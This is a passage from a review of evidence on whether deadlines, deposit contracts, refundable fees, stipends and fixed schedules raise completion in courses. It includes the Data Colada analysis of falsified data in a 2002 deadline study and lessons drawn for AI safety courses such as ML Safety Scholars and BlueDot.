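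Hyndman had also sent the files to the researchers Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson, who write the blog Data Colada. Their first post on the study, *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (2026), shows that the proofreading file reproduces all nine averages and all nine standard errors in the paper's main figure. This is strong evidence that the published results came from this file, or from one with the same numbers. The post then describes four problems with the file.

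The effect is implausibly large. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread among individuals, is about 1.8 for the difference in height between men and women. It was 2.5 for evenly spaced deadlines compared with a last-day deadline. 90% of the people with spaced deadlines made more than 100 corrections, and nobody with the last-day deadline did. Proofreading ability varies a great deal from person to person, so it is hard to believe that changing the due date could separate two groups more cleanly than sex separates people by height.

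Of the 20 people with the last-day deadline, 18 also had a "twin" who made the same number of corrections as they did on all three texts. The twins' identification numbers were always ten apart, as in S1 and S11. The other two conditions had no twins. This regular pattern looks as if somebody copied a block of rows, although a single pair might match by chance.

In the original data, answers that should have been related showed little or no relation. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means they are unrelated. In the replication, performance on one text correlated with performance on another at between 0.74 and 0.90. In the original data, the figures were between 0.03 and 0.27, as if skill at finding errors in one text had almost nothing to do with skill at finding them in the next. The participants' ratings had the same problem, since people who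 said they liked the task more did not say they found it more interesting.

The last problem is in people's estimates of how many minutes they spent on each text. Most people round such estimates to numbers like 20 or 30, and in the replication 85% of the estimates were round numbers. In the original data only 11.7% were, close to the 10% that would come from picking numbers at random.

Hyndman and Bisin had also noticed that the average earnings in the published figure do not match what the stated pay rule gives for the average corrections and days late. Under that rule, many participants should have ended up owing money. When Hyndman and Bisin asked about this in 2014, Ariely recalled that the problem had never come up.

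Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2026) examine the grades from the executive course in their second post, *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)*. They tried to work out how the final grades were calculated from the five component grades. In the section with evenly spaced deadlines, the final grade is the average of the five components, with everyone given full marks for participation. In the section with self-chosen deadlines, the same rule gives the recorded final grade for 36 of the 49 students. The other 13 recorded grades differ from the calculated ones by −20, −10, −6, +4 or +10. These whole-number differences suggest that someone edited the grades by hand.

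Twelve of the 13 changes favor the hypothesis that spreading out deadlines improves grades. All the students whose grades were lowered had bunched their deadlines, and five of the six whose grades were raised had spread them out. With the changes undone, students who chose to spread out their deadlines averaged 84.9, significantly below the 88.8 of students whose teacher spaced the deadlines for them, so the finding that they had nearly caught up no longer holds.

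Simonsohn and colleagues established that someone changed the grades after the paper was first submitted. Wertenbroch had posted a draft online in 2001, while the paper was under review. The draft does not contain the finding about students who spread out their deadlines. For the difference between the two sections, it reports a test statistic of 2.92, which matches the grades calculated by the simple rule. The published paper reports 3.03, which matches the altered grades. Wertenbroch also still had the journal's reviews from 2001, in which a reviewer asked for the same analysis that produced the desired result because of the changes.

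The gap between the two sections doesn't depend on the 13 altered grades, because the changes left the self-chosen section's average at 85.76. The gap is still poor evidence that spaced deadlines work, because the sections may have differed in other ways. Bisin and Hyndman also found no significant gain in the grades for the three papers alone, which were the only work with deadlines that differed between the sections.

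Neither post identifies who altered the data, though Simonsohn and colleagues note that the files list "Dan Ariely" as the last person to save them. In August 2026, Ariely (2026) wrote in *An Update* that the data contained "serious anomalies" and that he could not answer the questions about them from his records or memory. He said he would cooperate with the retraction. In a video later that month, he told viewers who had believed in committing to deadlines to "believe it less". He said that the data could not be trusted and that he did not yet know how this had happened.

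Wertenbroch asked the journal to retract the paper on 23 July, three days after he saw the drafts of the posts. He calls the evidence of tampering convincing and says that much or all of the data is false. By his account, he ran one early pilot study, helped edit the manuscript, and never had the data for the published experiments. He also asks readers to distinguish whether people will set themselves costly deadlines from whether those deadlines improve their work.

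### People do choose binding deadlines

The replication provides evidence, independent of the retracted paper, that people will set themselves deadlines. About nine in ten of the participants who could set their own deadlines set binding ones, with a $2 penalty for each day they were late. On average, the three deadlines fell 11.6, 7.8 and 4.2 days before the end of the three weeks.

Fewer people choose a deadline when missing it means losing the whole payment, but a substantial number still do. Bisin and Hyndman (2020), in *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*, paid students at New York University to put long lists of made-up words into alphabetical order. Some students had one list to do in a week, and 31% of those who could set an earlier deadline did so. Others had three lists to do in two weeks, and between 33% and 62% of them, depending on the session,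 set an early deadline for the first. The lowest figure came from a session at the end of the semester, when students were presumably busiest.

Perhaps these students only wanted something to jog their memory. In a working paper on the same experiment (Bisin and Hyndman, 2014, revised 2018), the researchers describe an extra session that tested this. If deadlines were serving as reminders, students who could get daily reminder emails should have had less use for them. Instead, 31 of the 39 students who could have reminders set a deadline, compared with 6 of the 16 who could not. (Nobody was willing to pay $3 for the reminders, and a quarter of the students turned them down when they were free.)

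The students who set deadlines also rated themselves as less conscientious than those who did not. This fits the theory of present bias, in which only people who foresee their own procrastination have a reason to commit themselves. Some of the commitments were very mild, though, since many of the deadlines for the single list fell less than 12 hours before the final one.

### Whether deadlines improve results

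Bisin and Hyndman's experiment is also one of the two best tests of whether deadlines help people finish. In 2010 and 2011, 278 students took part. They earned $20 for a correct list if they had only one to do, or $15 for each correct list if they had three. They worked at home whenever they liked, but had to complete each list within two hours of opening it. If they made a mistake, the software showed that there was an error but not where. They earned nothing for a list completed after its deadline.

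The other test comes from Burger, Charness and Lynham (2011), in *Field and online experiments on self-control*. They offered 74 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, $95 for studying 75 hours in a monitored library room over five weeks. Half of the students could divide the hours as they liked. The others also had to reach a total of 12 hours by the end of the first week, 24 by the second, 36 by the third and 48 by the fourth. Anyone who missed a weekly target lost the whole $95.

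| Experiment | No interim deadlines | Evenly spaced deadlines | Self-chosen deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisin and Hyndman, one list (share of lists completed) | 45.6% | not tested | 57.1% |
| Bisin and Hyndman, three lists (share of lists completed) | 47.0% | 40.6% | 36.8% |
| Burger and colleagues, 75 hours of study (share of students who finished) | 61.1% | 39.5% | not tested |

The figures for self-chosen deadlines include everyone who had the choice, whether or not they used it, which avoids a selection effect.

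Completion was lower with evenly spaced deadlines in both experiments, though neither result is firm. In the library experiment, 15 of 38 students finished with weekly requirements, compared with 22 of 36 without them, a difference just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.062). With so few students, the results are compatible with anything from no effect to a loss of more than 40 percentage points.

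The only statistically significant difference in the table is between 47.0% and 36.8% for three lists. The reported p-value of 0.043 is what a standard test gives when it treats all 384 lists as independent, but they came from 128 students, and a student who gave up on one list very often gave up on the rest. Allowing for this would make the result less certain. The 11-point advantage of self-chosen deadlines for a single list could also easily be due to chance. The figures show no sign that deadlines raise completion, and they don't prove that deadlines lower it.

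The records of when people worked are more informative than the totals. Bisin and Hyndman's students with evenly spaced deadlines completed many lists just before each due date. By the due dates for the first two lists, they had completed at least as many as students without interim deadlines. They then had to stop, while the others kept finishing lists and overtook them. The deadlines got students to work earlier, but they also shut out people who would have finished late.

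The library experiment shows the same thing. In their 2010 working paper, Burger and colleagues found that only 14 of the 22 students who finished without weekly requirements would have met them. The other eight fell behind at some point and caught up, which under the weekly rule would have cost them the $95. That alone would lower the completion rate from 61.1% to 38.9%, close to the 39.5% in the group with weekly requirements.

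The weekly requirements may also have put people off starting. Nine of the 38 students who had them never logged an hour, compared with two of the 36 in the free group. Of the students who started, 52% of those with weekly requirements met them, and 41% of those in the free group would have. The requirements may have kept a few people on pace and deterred others, but this is a guess because each group had only about 30 starters.

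Difficulty also kept students from finishing, and a due date could not remove it. Before they began, Bisin and Hyndman's students estimated their chances of finishing everything at 83% to 91% on average. Of the 95 students who were assigned three lists and completed none, 67 had submitted at least one list with a mistake in it, so they had tried and given up rather than put the work off indefinitely. About 62% of students with one failed attempt never made another.

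Late starts made this worse. Students who opened a list a few hours before its deadline had less than a 50% chance of completing it, while those who began at least a week ahead had a 70% chance or better. Early starters may have been keener or more capable, so the difference may not all be due to time. But a student who makes a mistake with an hour left has little time to fix it, and students with interim deadlines started much closer to their deadlines.

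Bisin and Hyndman also estimated β, the weight people give to later payoffs. For present-biased students with one list, the estimate was 0.23, which is extreme. It rose to about 0.6 when the researchers counted a first attempt instead of a finished list, so much of what had looked like procrastination was overconfidence. They found no present bias among students with three lists, and suggest that a series of similar tasks leads people to plan. If they are right, deadlines help least with repeated work, such as weekly readings. This is tentative, because the estimates depend on a complicated model and on guessing from a survey which students were present-biased.

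### Evidence in favour of deadlines

Other studies do favour deadlines, or something close to them. Scientific American's *The Deadline Made Me Do It* describes research by Shu and Gneezy on gift certificates. Fewer than 10% of people redeemed a certificate that was valid for two months, whereas more than 30% redeemed one that was valid for two weeks. Those who never used theirs tended to agree that they had kept thinking they could do it later. This is the pattern that present bias predicts, and the effect is large. But redeeming a certificate takes one trip and no skill, and the reward comes at once. A deadline works best when postponement is the only obstacle. (The same article goes on to present the 2002 study as further support.)

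Behaviorist Book Club's *A procedure for maintaining student progress in a personalized university course* summarises a much older study that comes closer to coursework, a 1974 experiment by Miller and colleagues with ten college students on a self-paced course. The teacher gave each lesson a firm due date, and students who missed dates got two warnings and then had to leave the course. The number of lessons students completed tripled. The sample is very small, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the due dates from that of the threat of removal. It does suggest that hard deadlines can work when people have a lot to lose and get a warning or two first. In the library experiment, by contrast, participants could lose everything after a single bad week.

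The largest trials tested goals instead of deadlines. *Using Goals to Motivate College Students* (Clark, Gill and colleagues, 2016) reports two field experiments with almost 4,000 students in total. In one, asking students to set a goal for their performance in the course had only a small effect. In the other, students asked to set a goal for the number of online practice exams they would complete did more of them and also did better in the course. With samples this large, the result is more reliable than anything in the table above. It is also a little surprising, because planning prompts failed in online courses, and neither prompts nor goals carry a penalty. Two differences are that these students named an amount of a particular kind of work and that they were at a university, where they already had grades to worry about.

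These results don't contradict the two experiments in the table. A deadline can get people to do something easy that they keep putting off, and the threat of expulsion can get students to finish their lessons. But we can't infer much from either finding about a demanding course that people take by choice and can leave whenever they like.

### How the study spread into productivity advice

Beeminder, a service that charges users when they fall behind on their goals, is an example of the 2002 paper's influence. Its blogger says he had believed the study since reading Ariely's popular book *Predictably Irrational* in 2008. He came to distrust Ariely about a year later, but around 2024 he wrote on the company's blog that the study "still seems like solid research to me", while advising readers to take it with a large grain of salt. The conclusion suited a company that sells commitment devices,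 and the experiments were easy to describe and seemed to match everyday experience.

After the first Data Colada post he published a correction that also quotes his earlier defence of the study. He adds that many studies still show that commitment devices work, and lists research on smoking, gym attendance, saving, sobriety, weight loss and data entry. Most of these studies involve staking money rather than setting due dates, so they don't support what the 2002 paper had seemed to show about spacing out coursework. The list also leaves out the experiments in which deadlines failed.

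### Setting deadlines for a course

A course designer can expect many learners to welcome deadlines, and to choose fairly early ones if asked, but this willingness is a poor guide to whether the deadlines will help. In Bisin and Hyndman's experiment, the students who could choose deadlines for three lists completed the fewest. If participants ask for more deadlines in a survey, the organiser learns what they want but still needs separate evidence that deadlines would raise the completion rate.

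There is a better case for using deadlines to get work done earlier. That helps when a group is about to discuss a text, even if people don't read more in total. The experiments cannot show how well this works, because participants worked alone for pay and lost only money by being late.

Excluding people who miss an interim deadline is hard to justify. More than a third of the students who finished the library task without weekly requirements had at some point been too far behind to have met such requirements. A course can set weekly dates and still let people catch up, as the Centre for Effective Altruism does when it asks for six sessions out of eight. Courses could also offer a short extension on the final deadline for larger work, such as BlueDot's projects, to anyone who has started.

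For technical exercises, a deadline for the first attempt may be more useful than one for the finished work. As in the alphabetising task, people can underestimate a programming exercise, get an error message that doesn't locate the error, and give up. Someone who first runs the code a week before the due date has time to ask for help. These experiments didn't test a deadline for starting, so an organiser who tries one should count how many people go on to finish.

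People who study alone have no one to enforce a deadline. The best evidence for them comes from the task goals in Clark and colleagues' trials, where missing a goal carried no penalty. It supports aiming to complete a set amount of specific work, such as four exercises from a problem set, rather than aiming to do well in the subject.

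## Deposits, fees and stipends paid for finishing

People who study alone can use a deposit contract to commit to a deadline. They hand over a sum, agree on a goal and a date, and get the money back only if someone else confirms that they met the goal.

Nobody can benefit from a contract they decline. What an organiser gains by offering one therefore depends on two numbers:

gain per 100 people offered it = percentage who accept × gain among those who accept

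If one person in 20 uses a device that raises its users' success rate by 40 percentage points, it adds two successes per 100 people, assuming that the offer has no effect on those who decline. A device that raises everyone's success rate by 5 points adds five.

The best evidence on both numbers comes from trials with smokers, where a urine or saliva test can settle whether someone has succeeded.

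### Two trials with smokers

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested a deposit contract with 2,000 smokers on the Philippine island of Mindanao. Staff from a local bank approached smokers in the street and offered a random group a savings account that took $1 to open. For six months clients could deposit money but not withdraw it, and a collector visited most of them every week. At the end they took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned the money, without interest, to clients who passed and gave everyone else's to charity.

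Of the 781 smokers who got the offer, 83 (11%) accepted. They deposited about $11 on average, roughly a fifth of a month's income. Two-thirds of them failed the test and lost their deposits.

The main result comes from a surprise test at 12 months, with no money at stake. Smokers who got the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, depending on how the researchers treated people who missed the test. That is a large relative gain, since only 9% to 15% of the control group passed. However, the lower estimate, which counts everyone who missed the test as a smoker, is only just distinguishable from zero.

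The contracts themselves can't account for all of it. By the paper's own counts, 21 of the 83 clients passed at 12 months, and 21 people are 2.7% of the 781. Even if none of them would have quit otherwise, that falls short of the lowest estimate. The rest must come from chance or from smokers who declined the contract. Giné and colleagues suggest that hearing about it may have encouraged some people to try. In the largest of the three recruitment rounds, 10.7% of those who declined passed the test, compared with 8.5% of the control group, a gap that could easily be chance. So the trial is fair evidence that the offer helped, but it puts the benefit to those who signed at no more than 25 points. (The paper discloses that Karlan was president of stickK.com, a website for commitment contracts, and that Zinman advised it.)

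Halpern, French and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation*, compared deposits with plain rewards. They randomly assigned 2,538 people, who were employees of the American company CVS Caremark or their relatives and friends, to usual care or one of four programmes. Two programmes paid about $800 in total to people who stayed off cigarettes for six months. The other two required a $150 deposit, which participants got back with another $650 if they quit and lost if they didn't. One programme of each type tied payments to the results of a group of six, and these group programmes did no better than the individual ones.

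| | Rewards | Deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Share who accepted | 90.0% | 13.7% |
| Gain among those who accepted (percentage points) | 10.7 | 30.8 |
| Gain among everyone offered it (percentage points) | 9.7 | 4.2 |

The gains are relative to usual care, under which 6.0% of people stayed off cigarettes for six months. The trial measured the bottom row directly, and the middle row is essentially the bottom row divided by the share of people who accepted. Deposits helped their users almost three times as much as rewards did, but produced fewer than half as many additional quitters because fewer people accepted them. To match rewards, deposits would have needed either about 31% of people to accept them or, at the actual acceptance rate, a 70-percentage-point increase in their users' success rate over usual care.

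Among people who signed up, 52.3% of those who paid a deposit quit smoking, compared with 17.1% of those who accepted a reward. Much of that gap arose because people willing to risk $150 were more likely to quit anyway. After adjusting for this, Halpern and colleagues put the advantage of deposits at 13.2 percentage points among people who would accept either programme. That figure relies on an estimate that, even without an incentive, the odds of quitting were about nine times as high for people willing to pay a deposit as for people who would accept only a reward. If the true ratio is 23, the top of the plausible range, the advantage shrinks to 6.4 points and is no longer statistically significant. A company that sells commitment contracts could therefore have a high success rate among its customers even if the contracts had little effect.

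By 12 months, about half of the people who had quit in each group no longer tested negative, and only the reward groups still did better than usual care.

Later evidence mostly supports rewards. *Vaping cessation interventions*, a review of trials, cites a Cochrane review of 33 studies that found high-certainty evidence that incentives help people quit smoking in the long term. It also cites a 2024 trial with 320 smokers on low incomes, in which adding payments to counselling and medication did not significantly improve results at 26 weeks. It is still unclear how to get more people to sign up for deposit schemes. In The Pharmaceutical Journal, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein asks whether a smaller deposit would attract more people and still be effective. He says that rewards are the better option if nobody finds a way to get people to enrol.

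### How far smoking results carry over to study

The low take-up of deposits probably carries over to self-directed study better than the gain does. People decline deposits because they are sure they won't need one, are short of cash or fear losing the money, and none of these reasons is specific to smoking. In the deadline experiments, at least three in ten participants would risk a payment they had not yet earned, whereas only 11% to 14% of the smokers would hand over money they already owned. This comparison also supports the claim, but it is only suggestive because the people and tasks were different.

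However, the bank staff in Giné and colleagues' study approached people in the street, and only 18% of the smokers they offered the contract wanted to quit right then. Someone who has just applied for a course is closer to committing, and might accept such a contract more readily.

The gain among users is harder to transfer to learners. A learner needs time and skills that a deposit can't supply, while a smoker succeeds by not doing something. Learners may also lack a good reason to keep trying, which smokers nearly always have. They can cheat more easily too, by joining a call and saying nothing or by copying an exercise. Giné and colleagues leave open whether their results would extend to exercise, weight loss or getting tasks done.

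### Commitment software in a statistics course

One randomised trial tested a commitment device in an online course, though without money at stake. Patterson (2015), in *Can Behavioral Tools Improve Online Student Outcomes?*, recruited 657 students from a free nine-week statistics MOOC at Stanford. All of them installed software that tracked their computer use, before they knew what else it would do. He then randomly gave each student one of four versions:

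- The basic version only tracked time.
- The commitment version set a daily limit on distracting websites and blocked them once the student had used it up.
- The reminder version showed a message after every half-hour on such sites.
- The focus version offered to block them for up to an hour when the student opened the course.

In the commitment version, each student's limit started at the goal they had named in a survey and applied automatically. Every morning, students got an email with their current limit, asking whether they wanted to change it. Students who went over the limit could still unblock a site by giving a reason.

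Completion rose by 11 percentage points with the commitment version, from a base of about 27%. Students also spent 5.5 more hours on the course and handed in about one more of the nine homework assignments. The reminder and focus versions each changed completion by about one point, which is indistinguishable from zero.

This result is encouraging, but the trial was small, with about 165 students in each group. The 95% confidence interval for the gain in completion runs from roughly 1 to 20 percentage points. Planning prompts also had strong results in their first trials but no effect when tested across 247 courses.

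It is also unclear why the software worked. Students spent an average of 54 minutes a day on distracting sites, compared with 56 in the basic group. Their average limit was 2.7 hours a day, and they exceeded it only about four times in the whole course. These averages are too noisy to rule out a saving of a few hours in total, but they don't show that blocking freed the time. The morning email may have helped by reminding students of the course. Patterson acknowledges this possibility, though his half-hourly reminders had no effect.

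The students most likely to do well anyway gained the most. Patterson used the survey to predict each student's results and divided the class into fifths by predicted result. The commitment version added 1.8 homework assignments in the top fifth and none in the bottom fifth. This fits the idea that a commitment device helps people who want to do the work and are capable of it. There is little evidence yet that giving each learner the tool that suits them would help. *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions (2026)* reanalysed the trial in 247 courses and estimated that matching exercises to students would change completion by 0.18%, give or take 0.26%.

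Low take-up limits this device too. Only 18% of the course's active students joined the study, for which Patterson paid up to $12 in gift cards. If an organiser offered the software on the same terms and it helped users as much as it did here, completion across the whole course would rise by about two percentage points. Students who did install it, though, started with a default limit, so none were lost at a sign-up page, and they changed the limit only about once on average. A deposit lacks this advantage because students must first enter a card number.

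### Refundable fees

An ordinary fee, once paid, does nothing to counter present bias, because the money is gone whether or not the learner finishes. High completion among paying learners doesn't show otherwise. *Widening Access to Applied Machine Learning with TinyML (2021)* reports that 44% to 59% of paying learners passed each of three edX courses, compared with the 5% to 15% typical of MOOCs, but that lower range mostly describes people who paid nothing.

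A fee refunded on completion works like a deposit, because the learner can still lose the refund until they finish. The education company Udacity, for example, offered to return half the tuition to anyone who completed one of its "nanodegrees". A columnist at Inside Higher Ed saw the appeal, especially for students who had done nearly everything and never bothered with the paperwork, but objected that such a refund would mostly reward the wealthiest students and punish those already struggling.

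Some experimental evidence suggests that paying first and getting the money back changes how people think about a course. CUHK Business School's *The problem with free courses* describes experiments by the marketing researchers Catherine Yeung and Lee Yih Hwai with hundreds of undergraduates in Hong Kong and Singapore. In one, students considered buying short extracts from a guide to good writing. Some learned that their university would cover the fee, and others that they would pay first and get a refund later. Across the experiments, the refund groups thought more about what they would learn, expressed more determination and were more likely to return to the task. Yeung proposes that people open a mental account when they pay and want the benefits to balance it.

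This supports the suspicion that money already spent still affects what people do. But returning to a short task is very different from finishing an eight-week course, and the experiments didn't measure completion. Yeung also expects that more people would sign up if the fee were waived, and low uptake is what undermined deposits in the CVS trial.

A deposit refunded only at the end gives learners little reason to read tonight, because missing one chapter rarely stops a learner from finishing. Suppose that skipping tonight's reading raises the chance of losing the deposit by ten percentage points. The deposit then has to be ten times as large to have the same effect. The learner with β = 0.5, who would read rather than skip for good once 2 units were at stake, now needs 20. Refunding part of the deposit each week gives every week its own stake, and one bad week no longer forfeits all of the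 money, as it did in the library experiment.

Delay can also weaken rewards. Patterson cites a 2012 study by Levitt and colleagues in which high-school students did better on a test when they would be paid immediately afterwards, but no better than a control group when they would be paid a month later. A single cheque at the end of a summer would motivate learners even less in the first week.

### ML Safety Scholars

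In the summer of 2022 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, ran an online course in machine learning and its safety that paid students, mostly undergraduates, a stipend. More than 450 people applied and the organisers admitted just over 100. Thomas Woodside, who managed the programme, reports that 63 of those admitted graduated and 41 dropped out, a completion rate of 61%.

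The stipend was $4,500, or $500 for each of the nine weeks originally planned. Students who skipped the optional final project got $500 less. To graduate, students had to attend one discussion a week and pass all but two of the assignments, usually with a mark of at least 70%. They could resubmit work that failed. The organisers checked the assignments before paying, and students who dropped out did not receive the final stipend.

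The course covered machine learning, then deep learning (the training of large neural networks), then safety. Applicants had to confirm that they were available for 30 to 40 hours a week, which puts the stipend at about $12.50 to $17 an hour. Among graduates, 47% said they spent more than 30 hours a week and 78% more than 20, though many applicants had assumed that the stated hours were exaggerated.

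Even with $4,500 available, two in five students left. Some gave more than one reason:

| Reason for leaving | Students |
|---|---|
| Personal, family or health reasons | 13 |
| Wanted to spend the time on other things | 12 |
| Harder or more time-consuming than expected | 8 |
| Had plagiarised | 8 |
| Never submitted the first assignment or got in touch | 4 |
| Work or school | 3 |
| Confused by what staff had told them | 2 |
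| Unspecified | 6 |

A larger payment might have kept some of the 12 who preferred to do something else, but it would have done little for people who were ill or could not follow the material.

The organisers suspected 19 students of plagiarism, close to a fifth of those admitted. At least two seemed to have enrolled intending to copy everything, and the organisers expelled them. Woodside thinks the money probably made the problem worse, but he also blames his own rules. He had no clear plagiarism policy at the start and was reluctant to grant extensions. Students who fell behind could drop out, cheat or ask for an extension anyway, which they would nearly always get. He suspects some left because they thought an extension was impossible. He would now give everyone some late days to use for any reason.

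His other main regret is about deadlines. Each week's work was due on the Monday a full week after that week ended, so students didn't start week 5, including its lectures, until week 6. He extended deadlines for the whole class several times and cancelled one assignment. He recommends frequent, spaced deadlines that fall as soon as the work should be done. The interim deadlines in the earlier experiments shut out slower students, but combining frequent deadlines with late days might avoid that.

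Without the rule about the two assignments, the completion rate would have been about 55% instead of 61%. Students originally had to pass everything, but Woodside relaxed this because about six of them probably wouldn't have graduated in time. He thinks the discussions went badly because there were too few teaching assistants to lead them, and some students sat in breakout rooms with their cameras off. Women were much more likely than men to drop out. Woodside says he should have followed up more with students who were falling behind.

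Every student was eligible for the stipend, so none of this shows how much it raised completion. The programme also chose its students from a large pool and gave them marked assignments, teaching assistants, 16 office hours a week and a credential. Any of these could have raised completion too.

In an anonymous survey, most graduates said they wouldn't have done the programme without the stipend, and only five said the money was their main motive. The answers are useful, but they concern joining. A stipend lets a student turn down a summer job, and it would do that even if the organisers paid it unconditionally. Making it depend on passing assignments is a separate measure, meant to stop people from leaving. The survey can't separate the two, and it left out the 41 people who dropped out. (The stipends of full-time research programmes serve mainly the first purpose.)

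A trial could separate them by paying a random half of the students every week and the other half only after they passed that week's work. But with about 52 students in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of around 27 percentage points or more.

Stipends are also expensive because they go to everyone who finishes, including those who would have finished anyway. Suppose that half of these students would have graduated if the money had not depended on it. Then making the stipend conditional produced 11 extra graduates, and the programme paid graduates up to $283,500 in stipends, or about $26,000 for each extra graduate. That is a lot to pay for motivation alone, though a fairer estimate would also count the students who could not have afforded to come without the stipend. Deposits don't have this cost, because people who succeed only get back their own money.

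### Why BlueDot did not charge

BlueDot Impact considered charging a fee for its alignment course in 2024 because it depended mostly on grants and wanted to be more independent. It also thought that people's willingness to pay would show whether they valued the course. Jones (2024) explains in *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* why it decided against charging upfront.

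In interviews, BlueDot asked people what price would be so low that they would doubt the course was any good, and what price would be so high that they wouldn't buy it. The lower prices ranged from $10 to $500 and the upper ones from $85 to $2,000. Many people's ranges did not overlap, including those of potentially strong participants, so no single price would have suited everyone. Most applicants also named prices well below what recent graduates thought the course was worth, so BlueDot would have had to charge people before they knew its value.

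Several potentially very strong applicants said the cost would stop them from taking part. They were often students or civil servants, who earn much less than people in technology companies and can't get an employer to pay. A fee would therefore have raised the completion rate partly by turning away people BlueDot wanted.

A refundable deposit answers part of this objection, because students who finish get their money back and the most they would pay for a course matters less. But they still need the cash at the start and must be willing to risk it. In the CVS trial, 86% of people declined to put down $150, even though they would have got it back with another $650 if they succeeded. BlueDot's interviews were about prices, so they don't show how many applicants would accept a deposit.

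Scaling the deposit to income would address the shortage of cash more directly, though BlueDot would have to ask about people's finances or take their word. It might not attract many more people. Only 11% of clients in Giné and colleagues' study signed up, even though they could open an account with $1 and choose every later payment themselves. Convenience made some difference, as 12% accepted when a collector would come to them, compared with 4% when they had to go to a branch.

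A compulsory deposit would avoid low take-up among participants, but only because people unwilling to pay would drop out at the application stage. Suppose 100 people would join a free course and 50 would finish. If a required deposit puts off 60 of them and 36 of the remaining 40 finish, the completion rate rises from 50% to 90%, but the number of people who finish falls from 50 to 36. An organiser who tracked only the completion rate would miss that drop.

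Making a deposit optional reduces the harm, but it probably does little to raise the overall completion rate. If 14% of participants accepted a deposit and it raised their chance of finishing by 20 percentage points, the overall rate would rise by just under three points. A trial would need more than 5,000 people in each group to detect that reliably. An organiser could still reasonably offer a deposit, as long as nobody's place depends on accepting it, because the few who want one may benefit a good deal.

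Refunds and stipends should depend on something within the learner's control, such as attending six of eight sessions or attempting each exercise. Paying people based on a judge's opinion of their project encourages the copying that Woodside found. People who fall ill or decide in the first two weeks that the subject is not for them should get their money back, although each exception also gives procrastinators a way to quit without losing their money.

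A programme that already pays its students could use deposits without asking them for cash. Anderson, Horn and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Combined Financial Incentives and Deposit Contract Intervention for Smoking Cessation*, let some low-income smokers in Connecticut put payments they had earned for not smoking into a deposit contract. Students could similarly deposit part of their stipend from the first weeks and get it back if they finish the later ones, so they would not need savings.

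## Experiments with study groups, coaches and fixed schedules

Most cohort courses, including BlueDot's, rely on a timetable, peers who notice an absence and a person in charge, rather than on deposits or stipends. Participants get all three together, so a course's completion rate can't show which of them matters. Researchers have tested them more or less separately, though never on people studying alignment and often on students who had a degree at stake.

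### Fixed schedules

A fixed schedule can set when material is released and when learners must finish it. *Staggered Versus All-At-Once Content Release in Massive Open Online Courses* (Mullaney and Reich, 2015) compares two release schedules, using consecutive 2013 runs of Harvard's online course on the heroes of ancient Greece. The first run released the material in instalments over four months, and the second released it all on the opening day. Persistence, participation and completion differed little between the two runs.

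The instalments did not even keep students on the same schedule. Reich (2015), in *Practical Guidance from MOOC Research*, writes that very early in the first run, more than half of each week's active students were off the recommended syllabus. In the second run, almost nobody followed it except a few hundred Harvard students who had to. He advises course designers to release everything at once but give people reasons to come back every week, because returning regularly predicted completion better than following the syllabus did.

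He also cites research finding that, for the same total hours, people who spread their study over more sessions were more likely to earn a certificate. This held even when the researchers compared two courses taken by the same person, so lasting differences between people, such as ability, don't explain it. The person could also have cared more about one of the courses, which the comparison doesn't rule out.

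Comparisons involving deadlines show much larger gaps. *Deadlines and MOOCs* (Ihantola, Fronza and colleagues) compares two versions of a free programming course that the University of Helsinki offered in 2019. One had weekly release dates and fixed deadlines, and 45% of its 3,546 students were still active in the last of its seven weekly units. The other had no deadline except a closing date about a year later, and 13% of its roughly 4,700 students reached the last unit.

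The paper attributes the gap mostly to the first week, when 17% of students left the scheduled version and 50% left the self-paced one. But its weekly counts suggest that the later weeks mattered at least as much. Among students who got past week one, 55% of those with a schedule reached the final week, compared with 27% of those without. In each of weeks two through six, the self-paced version lost students at roughly twice the scheduled version's rate or more.

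Even so, the deadlines may not be the cause. Students chose their version, and each part of the self-paced version opened only after the scheduled version's deadline for that part. The self-paced version therefore probably attracted people who had missed the first deadline or doubted they could keep up. Self-paced students also had to complete 90% of one part's exercises before starting the next, while students on the schedule could continue with exercises unfinished. Those who reached the end of the self-paced version had worked on a median of 177 exercises, compared with 150 in the scheduled version. The 90% requirement may therefore explain some of the extra dropout.

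In *Can the On-Demand Model Work for Online Educational Platforms Like Coursera*, Lu, Bradlow and Hutchinson (2024) followed more than 67,000 people on an introductory marketing course. The course originally released its 32 short lectures week by week over four weeks, but in 2015 it switched to releasing them all at once. After the change, people completed three fewer lectures on average, scored 10% lower on quizzes, and took one or two fewer further courses in the next six months. But the share who paid for a certificate rose from 14% to 28%, and 13% of users kept coming back to take quizzes well after the four weeks. Davis reports in *Tepper School Research* that the researchers accept that a different mix of people may have enrolled after the change. The price had also changed, from a single fee to a monthly subscription.

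*To Schedule or not to Schedule* compares five runs of programming courses and also finds that more people took part in the unscheduled runs, but a larger share passed the scheduled ones. *What 27,156 Courses Tell Us About Cohort vs. Self-Paced Completion* (Crystal, 2026) reports completion rates of 53.4% for scheduled courses and 41.9% for open-access ones on the course platform Ruzuku. These figures are observational, and Crystal represents Ruzuku.

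The gap is large where people chose their format and small where Harvard changed only the release dates. In the randomised deadline experiments, interim due dates led people to do the work earlier but did not raise completion. A selection effect could explain this pattern, and so could a small, real benefit from deadlines. Nobody has randomly assigned learners on a free online course to a dated or an undated version, although that experiment would be cheap. None of these comparisons tests the effect of a weekly live discussion.

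### Peers who share a reward

Study partners may depend on one another for a reward, watch one another's progress, or only keep each other company.

In *Letting Down the Team*, Babcock, Bedard and colleagues (2014) tested how students respond when a reward depends on a partner's attendance as well as their own. Over two weeks, they paid 1,093 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, $2 for each visit of at least 40 minutes to a supervised study room in the library, up to four visits. Some students could also earn a $25 bonus by making four visits. Others got the bonus only if they and a randomly chosen classmate both made four. These partners stood next to each other at sign-up and exchanged names and email addresses, but did not have to study together. A further group had partners from another class whom they never met.

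| Condition | Average visits | Cost per visit |
|---|---|---|
| $2 a visit, no bonus | 1.09 | $1.77 |
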